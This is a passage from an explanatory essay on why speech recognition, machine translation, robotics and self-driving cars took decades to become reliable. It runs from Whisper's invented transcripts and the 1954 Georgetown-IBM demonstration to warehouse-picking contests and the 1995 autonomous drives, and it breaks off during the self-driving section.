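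Whisper, a recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022 and trained on 680,000 hours of audio, sometimes made up text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it in spring 2023 on 13,140 short clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or gave someone a false medical condition. When one person talked about calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

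Word error rate (WER) is a poor way to detect invented text. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper got two of the six words wrong and added a nine-word sentence about a mixing bowl, for a WER of 183%. An error that large is hard to miss in a single clip, but the clips averaged about 14 words, so a ten-word invention in 1.4% of them would raise the overall WER by only about one percentage point. Inventions are also harder for a reader to catch than ordinary mistakes, because a fluent false sentence lacks the kind of clue that would probably lead someone who sees "orchestra violence" to guess "violins".

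By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 clips that had produced invented text still did so. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no invented text on the same clips, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favored the other services, because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper had failed.

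Newer recognizers from other companies do have the problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a project on recognizing whispered speech, four of them produced text for 25% to 36% of clips that contained only noise, and the project's own method cut this to 4.5%. For Whisper itself, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a later version produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found a rate of 87% for the same version on a different set of clips, and cut it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal activity. These rates would be far lower in normal use, where most recordings consist largely of speech. But *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that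 developers have trained other recognizers on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass the defect on.

### Ordering at the drive-through

Fast-food drive-through orders are hard for a speech recognizer, even though the menu is short and customers mostly want the same things. The microphone also picks up engines, wind and passengers, and customers change their minds halfway through a sentence. In 2021 McDonald's said that a system at ten Chicago restaurants got about 85% of orders right, and that staff had to take over about one order in five. McDonald's expanded the trial with IBM to more than 100 restaurants, then ended it in 2024, after customers posted videos of orders going wrong.

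Presto Automation, which sold other chains a similar system, disclosed in 2023 that human workers, some in the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of its orders. Taco Bell had voice ordering at over 500 drive-throughs by August 2025, when its technology chief told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was rethinking where to use it. One customer had ordered 18,000 cups of water, apparently to reach a human.

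An accuracy of 85% is closer to human performance than it sounds. Mystery shoppers in the United States around that time found that ordinary drive-throughs also got roughly 15% of orders wrong, though that count included kitchen mistakes, which an automated order-taker wouldn't prevent.

### Which uses are dependable now?

Recording conditions still make a large difference. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, one of the most accurate open recognizers of 2025, had a word error rate of about 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks, but about 10% on recorded meetings and on company earnings calls chosen for their variety of accents. In a 300-word page, that is the difference between about five mistakes and about 30.

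Speech recognition is thus dependable for short commands, searching recordings, captioning clear speech, and dictation that the speaker checks. It isn't yet dependable enough to produce an unchecked record of what a patient or a witness said. In a 2018 study of doctors' dictated notes, Li Zhou and colleagues found errors in 7.4% of words in the software's drafts and 0.3% of words in the versions that doctors signed after review.

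Newer medical tools listen to the whole appointment and write the note themselves. In a randomized trial at UCLA, published in 2025, doctors who used one such tool, made by Nabla, spent about a tenth less time on each note than a control group. Doctors in the trial also reported that AI-written notes occasionally contained medically significant errors. An Associated Press investigation, published by Fortune (2024), found that Nabla had built its tool on Whisper and erased the recordings, so a doctor who doubted a sentence couldn't check it against the audio.

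### Rare cases or weak methods?

Until at least the 1990s, speech recognizers were failing in common situations, and their makers didn't have methods good enough to handle them, so rare cases can't explain most of the delay. Audrey failed on about half the digits when a new person spoke, and any telephone company would have had to handle new speakers from the start. Most rows in the table above also describe failures in common situations.

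Early speech researchers also lacked computing power and data. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) recall that the fastest computer available for routine speech research in 1976 had 4 megabytes of memory, and estimate that later systems had a million times as much computing power for training. Their view that the basic algorithms had changed little in 40 years seems to undervalue deep learning. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft trained an older kind of model and a deep neural network on the same 309 hours of phone calls. The network had a word error rate of 18.5% on the Switchboard test, compared with 27.4% for the older model. Since the data were the same, the improvement came from the method, though earlier computers would have struggled to run it.

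The long tail has mattered more since then. Huang, Baker and Reddy noted that unfamiliar names and terms are often the most informative words in a sentence, and that recognizers tended to confidently replace them with similar-sounding common words. There are too many such words for engineers to collect one at a time. Drive-through orders also have a long tail, with many combinations of noise, accent and odd requests.

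But some of the failures that surprised people after 2016 were common situations that developers had neglected. Millions of Americans speak African American Vernacular English, and almost every recording contains some silence. Such failures can be fairly easy to fix once somebody measures them. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a modification that cut Whisper's hallucinations on non-speech audio by over 80% without making it less accurate on speech.

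## Why did machine translation take decades to become dependable?

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into a computer on punched cards, and the machine printed them in English. Major American newspapers put the story on their front pages the next day. Free software that could give readers the gist of a foreign web page arrived more than forty years later, and hospitals still can't safely rely on such software without a human check.

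Georgetown University and IBM had built the system together. Its dictionary held 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Six rules chose between the equivalents or swapped word order based on the neighboring words. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the dictionary contained only what the sixty or so chosen sentences needed. Most of these sentences were about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause.

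The designers had fitted many of the rules to particular sentences. The Russian verb *stroyatsya* can mean "are constructed" or "line up", so they attached one code to the nouns for roads and houses and another to the noun for troops. The program read the code to pick the verb. Every additional noun would have needed its own code. In one sentence, through what Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery", the program chose the right verb because of a code on the word "compounds", although the subject was "science".

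Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might be translating important kinds of text in several languages. He also predicted that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times as many words as in the demonstration but only 17 times as many rules, so he must have expected new words to behave much like the old ones.

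### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first person with a paid post in machine translation, at MIT in 1951. By the end of the decade he had decided that the field's main goal was out of reach. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) makes the case with a short story about Little John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Translating this into French requires deciding whether "pen" means a writing pen or a playpen, because French has different words for them. Any reader knows it is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen.

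Bar-Hillel argued that no program could work out which meaning of "pen" was intended from the surrounding words. A rule that picks the writing pen whenever the word "inkstand" appears nearby gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right but fails on "The inkstand was in the pen", where the pen is an enclosure.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that engineers could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which nobody could write because there is no end to what people know. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and any one of them might settle the meaning of some sentence. A team that adds facts one at a time will therefore never finish, even if each sentence that depends on such a fact is very rare.

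Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and was ready to believe that some whole articles contain none. His argument shows that errors will remain, but not how many. He also warned that partial success makes the remaining work look small. By his estimate, a 20-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible translations if each word has two renderings on average. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four reduces the total to 81 (3⁴). That eliminates more than 99% of the candidates, but a fifth of the words are still undecided.

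Bar-Hillel called this an instance of the "80% fallacy". He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". Karpathy's rule that each additional nine of reliability takes equal work is optimistic by comparison. Bar-Hillel advised building systems that work with a human editor instead of waiting for full automation.

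### What ALPAC measured

In 1964 the US agencies funding machine translation research got the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on it, ALPAC. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect".

The committee cited an experiment in which people read Russian physics papers in English. Readers of raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After an editor corrected the output, the gaps shrank to 3%, 11% and 13%. But editing also eliminated the savings, since the Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. The edited translations took 109 days on average.

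ALPAC also printed sample translations from four systems. In an article on space biology, the Air Force's program translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words for "cell" and "tissue" also mean "cage" and "fabric". These words are common in biology papers, so the program's errors were not limited to rare cases.

The committee found the 1954 sentences more readable than these samples from ten years later, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the committee was comparing general-purpose systems, some still experimental, with a program built to translate a few dozen sentences. This makes the comparison unfair to the researchers, but it is still good evidence that the demonstration showed little about how well the method would work on ordinary text.

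The report ended substantial US government funding for about twenty years. Hutchins says that Georgetown's project and several others had lost their funding before it appeared, and that one at the University of Texas continued until 1975. He also thinks the government had spent $12–13 million on American translation research, not the $20 million the committee reported. Poor translation quality was only part of the reason for the cuts. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month, so machines had to compete with cheap, available human translators.

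### Weather bulletins and aircraft manuals

Machine translation first had lasting success in a narrow domain, Canadian weather forecasts. Canada publishes its forecasts in English and French, and translating them was so repetitive that few translators stayed in the job for more than six months. One translator suggested giving the work to a machine. The University of Montreal's translation group, TAUM, built a system called METEO, which went into daily use in May 1977.

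*The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) reports that METEO received about 11,000 words a day and translated 80% of them without help. When it met an unknown word or a construction that its grammar didn't cover, it passed the whole sentence to a human translator instead of guessing. Many of these rejected sentences contained typing errors or broke the weather service's style rules. The developers left the remaining failures alone, because Thouin thought it uneconomic to put much more effort into "rarer cases or errors in the original text".

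The 80% is the share of sentences that METEO completed, and Thouin wanted translators to be able to reread and correct those too. But the quality was evidently good. *TAUM-AVIATION* (Isabelle and Bourbeau, 1985) describes METEO as the only system of its time that produced high-quality translations without human revision. By then it was handling 8.5 million words a year.

The same group's next project shows how much METEO's success depended on its subject. The government wanted French maintenance manuals for a new patrol aircraft, and in March 1979 TAUM successfully demonstrated a system for the hydraulics manuals under television lights. An independent evaluator tested it a year later. *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation* (Macklovitch, 1984) reports that reviewers rated its sentences at about 80% of the human standard, but it produced nothing for about a third of the test material.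 With revision, its translations cost 18.3 cents a word, against 14.5 cents for human work. Each new dictionary term would cost about $49. The group ran out of funds and disbanded in 1981.

The aircraft manuals were much harder because Bar-Hillel's problem comes up throughout them. Macklovitch gives the example "Remove fitting and drain plug". A mechanic knows that this means taking off two parts, because nobody drains a plug. The program could interpret the instruction correctly only if someone had written into the entry for "drain" that people drain tanks and reservoirs but not plugs.

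### Learning from examples

Around 1990, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM found a way to avoid writing such entries. They gave a computer millions of words from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, in English and French, and let it estimate probabilities. To translate a French sentence *f*, it looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

The first factor is the probability of *e* occurring in English, which the computer estimates from English text. The second is the probability that a translator would turn *e* into *f*, which the computer estimates from the matched sentences. If "drain plug" is usually a noun in the examples, the computer will tend to treat it as one, even without a definition of "plug".

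Google launched a free service based on such statistics in 2006. Ten years later it began switching to neural networks, which take in a whole sentence before translating it, and reported that they cut errors by about 60% on average in several language pairs. Developers no longer had to add knowledge one dictionary entry at a time. Quality now depended on how much translated text existed, so it was better for languages such as French and Chinese than for languages with little text online.

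### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018 Microsoft claimed human parity in translating news from Chinese to English, as it already had in speech recognition. Hany Hassan and colleagues asked bilingual crowd workers to score translations one sentence at a time, and found no significant difference between their system and professional translators.

Two groups soon tested the claim again using Microsoft's own translations. One group, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk, asked professional translators to choose between the machine's version and a human's. When the translators judged single sentences for accuracy, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. A system that translates each sentence separately may, for example, give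 the same company two different names, which a reader can notice only by seeing both sentences.

Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been translated from English, and such text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. For sentences originally written in Chinese, raters preferred the human translations to the machine's, and professional translators saw a larger gap than other raters did.

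The system was very good by any earlier standard, since professionals preferred its work to a human translator's for more than a third of whole articles. But the claim of parity held only for isolated sentences, scored by people who weren't professional translators, on a test set where half the source text had itself been translated from English.

A small remaining error rate can also matter a great deal. In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues ran 100 sets of emergency-department discharge instructions, containing 647 sentences, through Google Translate. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones contained errors that could have caused significant harm. The sets averaged six or seven sentences, so if the dangerous errors fell at random, about 14% of the Spanish sets and 40% of the Chinese sets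 would contain at least one.

### Translation in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose language models now do much of the best machine translation. The field's main comparison is the annual evaluation at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, whose organizers have had trouble keeping the test difficult. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, says that the top systems have mostly "solved" an expanded version of the 2024 test and that the 2026 test is significantly harder.

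WMT (2026) planned to test that year's entries on things a client might ask of a professional, such as keeping to a glossary, using the right level of formality, and translating a web page without breaking its code. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the entries in 21 language pairs. Large general models such as GPT 5.5 were consistently near the top and small open models near the bottom. These rankings don't show how often the best systems make a serious mistake. The paper also suggests that a language-model judge may penalize the freer choices of a human who translates from scratch, which would make it a poor way to tell whether machine translation matches human translation.

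It is harder to judge how dependable machine translation is for languages with little text. In 2021 Breena Taira and colleagues found that Google Translate kept the meaning of common emergency-room instructions 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% of the time in Armenian. Systems have improved a lot since then, but it is hard to say by how much. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that people judged only half of the language pairs in the 2025 evaluation, and the rest got only automatic scores. Adding human judges wouldn't solve the problem, because *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that they agree with one another much less when they mark errors in these languages.

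### Have language models answered Bar-Hillel?

Today's language models translate "The box was in the pen" correctly, but that is weak evidence by itself, because the example is famous and has surely appeared in their training data. The Winograd schemas, a test that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, are more informative. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. A French translator has to know which, because *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine. Vid Kocijan and colleagues report in a review of the test that language models were getting more than 90% of such questions right by 2019.

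So Bar-Hillel was wrong that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen". He assumed that people would have to write the encyclopedia, but language models learned much of its content from ordinary text. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, reporting a growing conviction that automatic translation, even of scientific texts, would "never approach that of qualified human translators". That prediction has also failed for widely used languages.

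He was right that some cases would remain, though many now have a different cause. To translate "my cousin" into Chinese, a translator needs to know the cousin's sex, side of the family, and whether they are older or younger than the speaker. If the document doesn't give these facts, general knowledge can't supply them, and a careful translator would ask the author.

His advice to keep a human editor has also lasted, at least where mistakes are dangerous. A US health regulation issued in 2024 required hospitals and insurers that use machine translation to have a qualified human translator review any text where accuracy is essential. Even Canada's weather service, which once used METEO, went back to human review. A notice on CanadaBuys, the government's procurement site, describes the weather service's newer software, built from its past translations, as a tool for producing a "first pass".

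## Why have robots been slow to get from laboratory demonstrations to everyday work?

In 1961 General Motors put the first industrial robot, Unimate, to work at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot metal parts out of a die-casting machine. The arm had no camera and repeated a stored sequence of positions. This worked because the machine delivered the same part to the same place every time. Carmakers later filled their plants with welding and painting arms that worked on the same principle.

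METEO's developers were lucky to find a subject as repetitive as weather forecasts. Factory engineers can create similar repetition themselves by fixing the shape of the part, its position and, for robots with cameras, the lighting. According to *Laundry duty getting you down?* (2011), commercial robots could fit identical parts together flawlessly but could not "deal with novelty". Three well-documented tests between 2010 and 2015 show roughly how much difficulty novelty caused.

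### A heap of towels

Cloth changes shape when touched, so every towel in a heap presents a new problem. Ness (2010), in *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*, explains that standard factory methods could already fold a towel from a known starting position, but the hard part was picking one out of a heap and getting it into that position. Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot to turn each towel in front of two cameras and look for its corners. Once it held two neighboring corners, it could start folding. If it detected a mistake it couldn't correct, it dropped the towel and began again.

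A robot folded 50 out of 50 towels it had never encountered, of various sizes and materials. That result rules out a failure rate above about 6% for similar towels. But MIT Technology Review's *From the Labs* (2010) reported that each towel took about 20 minutes, so a load of ten would have taken more than three hours.

By 2015 the team had cut the time to a minute and a half, according to KPBS (2015), though the robot could still fail on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out onesie. In *SpeedFolding* (2022), Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues used a neural network to choose where two arms should grip a crumpled garment and whether to fling it or drag it flat. The system folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with three to six for earlier systems, and succeeded 93% of the time. T-shirts are harder to fold than towels, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable, but speed had clearly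 improved far more than reliability.

### A warehouse shelf

Amazon employs people to take products off warehouse shelves and put them in containers. In 2015 the company held a contest, the Amazon Picking Challenge, to see whether robots could do a simplified version of this job. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the rules. Each robot had 20 minutes to pick 12 items from 12 bins without human help. The teams knew all 25 possible products in advance, the software received a list of what each bin contained, and the bins were much emptier than those in a real warehouse.

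The winning robot, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one. The runner-up picked seven correct items and the third-placed robot three. The 26 teams picked 36 correct items in total, and about half scored nothing. Correll and colleagues put the best robot's speed at about 30 items an hour, with a 16% failure rate. A person doing a harder version of the job picks about 400 an hour with very few errors.

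The contest used just 25 products, but the robots failed in many different ways. One robot did well in warm-ups, but then its team drew an arrangement with a bottle of glue alone in the lower left bin. As the arm moved toward that bin, its vacuum hose wound around the arm, which had never happened in testing. Duke University's team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the convention hall's lights. Rubber ducks sometimes arrived in plastic bags, which caused problems for the vision software, and the crayon boxes came in two designs. When the packaging varied, the organizers let teams choose the version they preferred, but a warehouse robot has to handle whatever the supplier sends.

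Robots improved quickly at picking items from bins. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the top ten teams' average picking score rose 38% in 2016, even though the bins were more cluttered. The winner still picked only nine of its 12 items.

### A disaster course

Also in 2015, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge, which tested robots for work in places like the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant. The tasks included driving a car and getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. According to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks on battery power, and DARPA severely degraded their communications. Human operators could instruct the robots over this poor connection.

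Only three teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, collected the teams' own explanations of what went wrong:

- All of the top six teams had major operator errors, which led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task.
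- A drill bit slightly longer than the one in practice caused trouble even for KAIST.
- One robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimeters and fell.
- Three teams had software bugs that they had missed despite extensive testing in simulation and on replicas of the course.
- The robot that Atkeson's own team used, a humanoid called Atlas, broke down every few hours or, at best, every few days. Its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time.

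Atkeson and colleagues wrote of their own field, "There is something wrong with robotics." Researchers had released many convincing videos, but most robots performed poorly when somebody else controlled the test. Behaviors that worked perfectly in the laboratory became erratic even on supposedly identical DARPA equipment.

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was meant to be hard, and the robots improved a lot between the 2013 trials and the finals. Robohub notes that only three of 16 teams won more than half the available points in the trials, when robots had power cables and constant communication with their operators. In the harder finals, ten of 23 teams did.

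### Why physical work is hard to make reliable

The Berkeley robot's slowness and the near-total failure at the picking contest suggest that robotics then resembled speech recognition before the 1990s. Robots struggled with ordinary towels and groceries, so rare cases can't explain most of their failures. The winding hose and the longer drill bit belong to the long tail of rare cases, which would have remained a problem even if robots had handled the ordinary ones.

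Contact is one of several features of physical work that make both kinds of failure harder to remove. Whether a jar slips depends on friction and on how hard the fingers press, which a camera can't measure directly. Twenty of the 25 picking teams that answered a survey ignored contact forces. At the DARPA finals, no robot used the stair railings, although people have good reason to hold on to them. Each new point of contact changes the equations that a robot's balancing software has to solve, so programmers tended to avoid contact even where it would have made the task physically easier.

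Friction is hard to simulate. Atkeson and colleagues list errors in their own models, including the effects of dust, humidity, leaking oil, warm motors and aging materials. They doubt that more simulated tests would have made much difference to their bugs.

Hardware also wears out, even when the control software is perfect. If a robot has 100 essential parts and each fails on average once in 10,000 hours, some part will fail about every 100 hours.

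Training data for robots is slow to collect because someone usually has to operate a robot to produce it. A robot that runs eight hours a day, 250 days a year, produces 2,000 hours of recordings a year. At that rate, one robot would need 340 years to match the 680,000 hours of audio that OpenAI used to train Whisper, its speech recognition model. OpenAI could use that much audio because people had already recorded it for other reasons.

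A robot's mistakes can also interrupt the work around it. A packing robot that handles 165 items an hour fails about every 36 minutes if it is 99% reliable, every six hours at 99.9%, and every 60 hours at 99.99%. If each failure stops the line for five minutes while somebody picks up a dropped item, the 99% reliable robot keeps the line idle for about an eighth of the time.

### Robots that learn many tasks

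Since 2024 many companies have tried to train one neural network to do many tasks on several kinds of robot. The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence builds networks called vision-language-action models. Its engineers start with a model already trained on images and text, so it can recognize objects such as a laundry basket. They then train it on recordings of people performing tasks through remotely operated robot arms. Given camera images and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", the model outputs the arm's next movements, then repeats the process with new images.

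A model that only copies people has a weakness. A small error can leave the arm in a position that the demonstrators never got into, where a second error is more likely. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method that lets the model learn from its own attempts as well:

1. The robot tries a task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.
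2. A second network learns from these attempts to predict how much longer the robot will need. This prediction, written as a negative number, is the value *V* of the current situation.
3. The engineers use *V* to judge each movement. If every second costs one point, the advantage of what the robot did over ten seconds is *A* = −10 + *V*(after) − *V*(before). Suppose the network expected a shirt to take another 60 seconds and now expects 40. Then *A* = −10 − 40 + 60 = 10, so the robot is ten seconds ahead of the forecast. If the network still expects 60, *A* is −10.
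4. The main model trains on good and bad movements alike, with a label that tells them apart. When the robot goes to work, the engineers give the model the "good" label, and it produces movements of that kind.

On some of the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. But running all day doesn't mean it got every drink right, and adding a nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would require halving the failure rate more than three times.

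Homes are a harder test because each has its own furniture and clutter. *π0.5* (April 2025) reported that an earlier Physical Intelligence model consistently succeeded at several chores, such as putting dishes in the sink, in three homes that were not in its training data. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a larger test in 2026 by the robot maker Figure, whose humanoids tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behavior. This is rapid progress, but the robots are still below 90% reliability.

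Physical Intelligence's next model, released in April 2026, matched the company's earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, according to The Decoder. It also folded T-shirts with 80% success on an industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. But success rates can still fall sharply when a task gets harder. In *RoboSPA* (2026), a test with five levels of difficulty, one model's success at arranging blocks by size fell from 91% on the first level to 8% on the last, while its success at putting bottles in a bin fell only from 95% to 61%.

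### Robots in paid work

Warehouses used robots long before robots could handle varied objects. Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed a million robots, but many carry shelves or carts across the floor while people do the picking. The same year, it introduced Vulcan, a picking and stowing robot with a sense of touch. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the item types in its warehouses and could alert a person to take over when it couldn't move something.

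Companies have also started earning money from robots that run on general-purpose models. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two partner companies, Ultra and Weave. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and Weave's fold clothes at a San Francisco laundromat. Ultra's robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives the packing rate as 165 items an hour and the laundry robot's autonomy as 92%. Remote workers step in when either robot has trouble.

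Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time, so its laundry robot would need about 38 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift. One remote worker could then look after perhaps a dozen of these robots at most, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. If Ultra measures autonomy the same way, its robot needed about 17 minutes of help per shift. Staffing also depends on the number of interventions per hour, which can't be calculated from these percentages. Seventeen minutes could mean 17 calls of a minute each or a hundred calls of ten seconds.

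Weave counts interventions per load of laundry and says that including its own data in the model's early training halved that number. Ultra also uses its remote workers' corrections to train the next model. These figures come from companies that sell the systems, but they describe work for paying customers, unlike any of the tests from 2010 to 2015.

Humanoid robots are further behind. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that shipments quadrupled in 2026, but most of the robots were still in laboratories and showrooms in October. Carmakers are among the most eager customers. BMW was expanding its tests at plants in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). But even in car factories, people were faster than humanoids in August 2026, according to Carscoops' *Walking,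 Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

### Is human dexterity still far off?

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, thinks investors in humanoid robots are wasting their money. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that even billions of dollars of training would not give these machines skillful hands.

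Brooks's main argument is that humanoids' training data captures too little about touch. Companies train humanoids largely on videos of people working and recordings of remotely operated robots. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, but a video of somebody finding a key in a pocket contains almost nothing about what the fingers felt. Speech and image recognition could improve with more data because engineers already knew how to record sound and light well. Brooks sees no comparable way of recording touch, so he expects that more of the same data won't solve the problem.

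Brooks also doubts that robots will improve as fast as computers have. A chip can shrink and still do the same calculation, but a robot arm has to lift a real load. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so shrinking them might eventually cut the price by a factor of four. Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, but thinks they won't look like people or today's models. He co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a stake in the argument, though a smaller one than his opponents have.

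Those who expect data and scale to solve the problem mostly point to results. Ultra says packing had a "long tail" of problems that traditional automation couldn't handle, and that general models improve with more data instead of more engineering hours. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% suggests that data on human behavior can help robots a lot, even if it lacks much of the information about touch. Many useful jobs may not need a human-like hand. Physical Intelligence's robots fold shirts and make coffee with simple two-fingered grippers, and 15 of the 25 picking teams surveyed in 2015 agreed that widespread use of robots didn't depend on developing human-like hands.

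This is strong evidence that robots can learn useful handling from the data companies have now. It is much weaker evidence about the hand skills Brooks emphasizes, because a robot that folds shirts with pincers may still be unable to find a key by feel. Brooks could be right about those skills and still underestimate how much paid work robots will do without them.

Reliability may hold back household robots longer than dexterity does. To get from Figure's 44% failure rate in unfamiliar homes to 1%, engineers would have to halve it five or six times. Physical Intelligence has released a new generation of its main model roughly every six months, so at one halving per generation this would take about three years. At a 1% failure rate, a robot that did 20 chores a day would still fail at one every five days. Most households could put up with that if the chore was folding towels, but probably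 not if it was carrying a pan of hot oil.

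## How did self-driving cars get from the first long drives to driverless service?

A single driving mistake can kill somebody. In July 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that did nearly all of its own steering. That November, a car from Ernst Dickmanns's group at the German armed forces' university in Munich drove itself most of the way to Odense, Denmark. The public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel 25 years later, in Phoenix, Arizona.

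### How far short the 1995 cars fell

The American van, Navlab 5, steered itself for all but 50 miles of the 2,850-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, or 98% of the way, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2015). Its software found the road in video images and chose a steering direction. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, as the institute's *Navlab 5* mentions in passing, so the 98% covers only steering.

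Dickmanns's car, VaMP, also controlled its speed. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, Dickmanns's own account, describes more than 1,600 km of driving with black-and-white cameras, at up to 180 km/h. The car changed lanes over 400 times, though the safety driver had to trigger each change because the software didn't monitor the road behind. InsideEVs reports that around 95% of the trip was automated.

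The distance between human takeovers gives a better idea of how far the cars had to go than figures like 95% and 98%, which make them look almost finished. VaMP's longest stretch without a takeover was about 160 km (100 miles), and the usual figure for its average is 9 km (5.6 miles). American drivers are involved in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to national figures that Waymo, the company behind the Phoenix service, uses in its safety research. That is about one crash every 300,000 miles, or about 54,000 times VaMP's average distance between takeovers. On this measure, VaMP was between four and five nines short of an ordinary driver. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US death rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles, or one death every 75 million miles, which would put the gap at about seven nines.

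Both figures overstate the gap, because a careful safety driver takes over early, often when nothing bad would have happened. If only one takeover in ten prevented a crash, the car was between three and four nines short of the human rate for ordinary crashes. On the other hand, it drove mostly on motorways, which are much simpler than city streets.

The share of distance driven automatically was also a poor guide to later progress. In 2015 the car-parts supplier Delphi sent an automated Audi 3,400 miles across the United States. Durbin (2015), in *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*, reported that the car steered itself 99% of the time and people took over only in difficult places such as a construction zone. That is one percentage point better than Navlab 5, although the Audi had far better sensors and software.

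### From a desert race to paying passengers

DARPA, the US defense research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entry covered about seven miles of a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six completed a course through a mock town with other traffic. Google hired several leading contestants and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo.

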